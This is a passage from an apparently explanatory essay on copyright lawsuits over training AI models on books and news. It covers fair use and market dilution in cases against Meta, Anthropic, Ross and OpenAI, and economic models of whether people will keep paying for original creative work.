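Authors have also tried to use copyright against AI companies that trained models on their books without permission. The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market or value (R Street Institute, *Market Dilution or Market Delusion*, 2026). A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it adds something new with a different purpose.

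The fourth fair use factor usually concerns copies that buyers could use instead of the original. Market dilution also covers competition from works that aren't copies. For example, a model may never reproduce a particular romance novel, but it can write thousands of others that compete for the same readers.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, the judge considered three kinds of harm. He found that Llama did not reproduce a meaningful amount of the authors' books, and that the authors had no right to control a market for licensing books as training data. He took the third harm, market dilution, more seriously but said it would depend on the type of work.

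Meta won because the authors suing it offered no real evidence of dilution. Winters and Mechling (2025) note in *From Input to Impact* that any "meaningful evidence" would have kept the case going.

A different judge in the same federal district had taken the opposite view of dilution days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He held that copyright law does not recognise competition from new books that copy nothing as a harm, according to Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs*.

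The first appeals court ruling on AI training came in September 2026, but it did not settle this disagreement. Ross Intelligence had used legal summaries owned by Thomson Reuters to build a competing search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross's system did not generate new works, and Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that it competed more directly with the original than the chatbots in the other cases do.

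The authors in the Meta case have not yet been able to appeal. In July 2026, the judge made them wait until a higher court could consider the issue together with related cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

The most important test now may be a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, brought by newspapers, publishers and authors including George R. R. Martin. In October 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether the judge should decide fair use without a trial. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose sales to large numbers of AI books built on the members' own titles. Authors Alliance, a group that supports fair use and employs Kang,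 called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that Julia Quinn, author of the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep other romances off the market.

The critics are right that copyright has always let new books take readers from old ones. The supporters' best point is that the company copied the books to build a machine that competes with their authors at enormous scale. A human rival normally buys or borrows the books they learn from, then takes months to write one. Whether copyright law should treat that difference as decisive is a policy question that cannot be answered with sales figures.

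Sales figures could still show how large the harm is. The study of self-published novels provides the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on copyrighted books. For example, if AI novels reduced human authors' sales by 6%, and models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have reduced them by 4%, unlicensed training would account for only two percentage points of the loss. Nobody has measured that difference for novels.

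A legal victory might bring authors money without reducing dilution. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated copies. Such a payment is a fixed cost, so it doesn't change the cost of generating one more novel. Even a 10% royalty on the price of using a model would raise the cost of the carefully generated novel only from $104 to about $114. To reduce the output of generated books, a court would have to order models withdrawn from use or made much worse at writing fiction.

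### Whether people will keep paying for original work

George Mason University's *What a seminal economics paper tells us about the future of creativity* summarises a reason for optimism offered by Jiasun Li, a finance professor. Li draws on a 1980 paper in which the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if share prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to research a company. But without research, new information would never reach the price. Some investors must therefore earn enough from research to cover its cost.

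Li compares a generative model to an investor who relies on existing prices. The model learns from what people have already written and can't report everything that has happened since. If everyone stopped creating, anyone with something new to offer would have little competition and could earn a lot. As more people created new work, each would earn less, until the last one only just covered their costs. In Li's account, human creators and AI can therefore coexist.

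The model doesn't show how many people can make a living this way. Suppose readers in a city would pay $500,000 a year for original local reporting, and each reporter costs $50,000, so the income supports ten reporters. If AI services summarise every story within minutes and take 80% of that income, the remaining $100,000 supports two reporters. Some stay, as Li predicts, but eight lose their jobs. An investor can profit by trading on information before others learn it. A reporter needs a similar head start, or a legal right to payment, and AI systems that can search the web shorten that head start.

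*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) considers creators who sell their work to an AI company as training data. If the company may take the work for free, it pays them nothing. Strong copyright doesn't fully solve the problem, they argue, because a company with few competitors can hold down the price it pays.

A standard calculation illustrates this. Suppose each unit of quality in a work is worth v dollars to the company, and a creator paid w dollars per unit will produce w units, because every extra unit takes more effort than the last. The company's profit is

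profit = (v − w) × w

which is highest when w is half of v. If v is $100, the company pays $50 and the creator produces 50 units, although it would be worth making 100.

Dai and colleagues find that the most original creators face the largest shortfall, which they call the "originality penalty", even though scarcity might be expected to raise their earnings. The AI company prefers representative data because it can learn more from a typical work about what most people write. In the simple calculation, if an unusual work is also worth $100 a unit to society but only $60 to the company, the company would pay $30 a unit and the creator would produce 30 units instead of 50.

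They also predict a "curse of precision". As a model improves, people rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike. The company then trains its next model on that work, and the model gets worse, even though people are still producing new material. Writers who took ideas from GPT-4 did produce more similar stories. But in the product-idea tests, most newer models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, so there was little sign of the predicted decline by early 2025.

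Li and *Market Design for AI* reach different conclusions partly because they consider different buyers. In Li's account, people pay for something new because they can't get it from a model. In *Market Design for AI*, an AI company buys the work, and its customers may never see the original. A novelist whose readers buy her books directly can escape the originality penalty, but a reporter whose stories reach people mainly through a chatbot may not. The penalty would also be smaller if several AI companies competed for the same material.

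Dai and colleagues propose that an organisation negotiate with AI companies on behalf of many creators and divide the money according to how much each contributes to society, so more original creators would earn more. Music collecting societies already negotiate for their members, but they usually divide royalties by how often people play each song. Measuring originality would be much harder than counting plays. Software can detect that a story is unlike others, but not whether anyone would want to read it. If the organisation paid for difference alone, someone could generate thousands of strange stories for a few cents each and claim a share. The researchers' model avoids this problem by assuming that the organisation has full information, and they present the proposal as a starting point.
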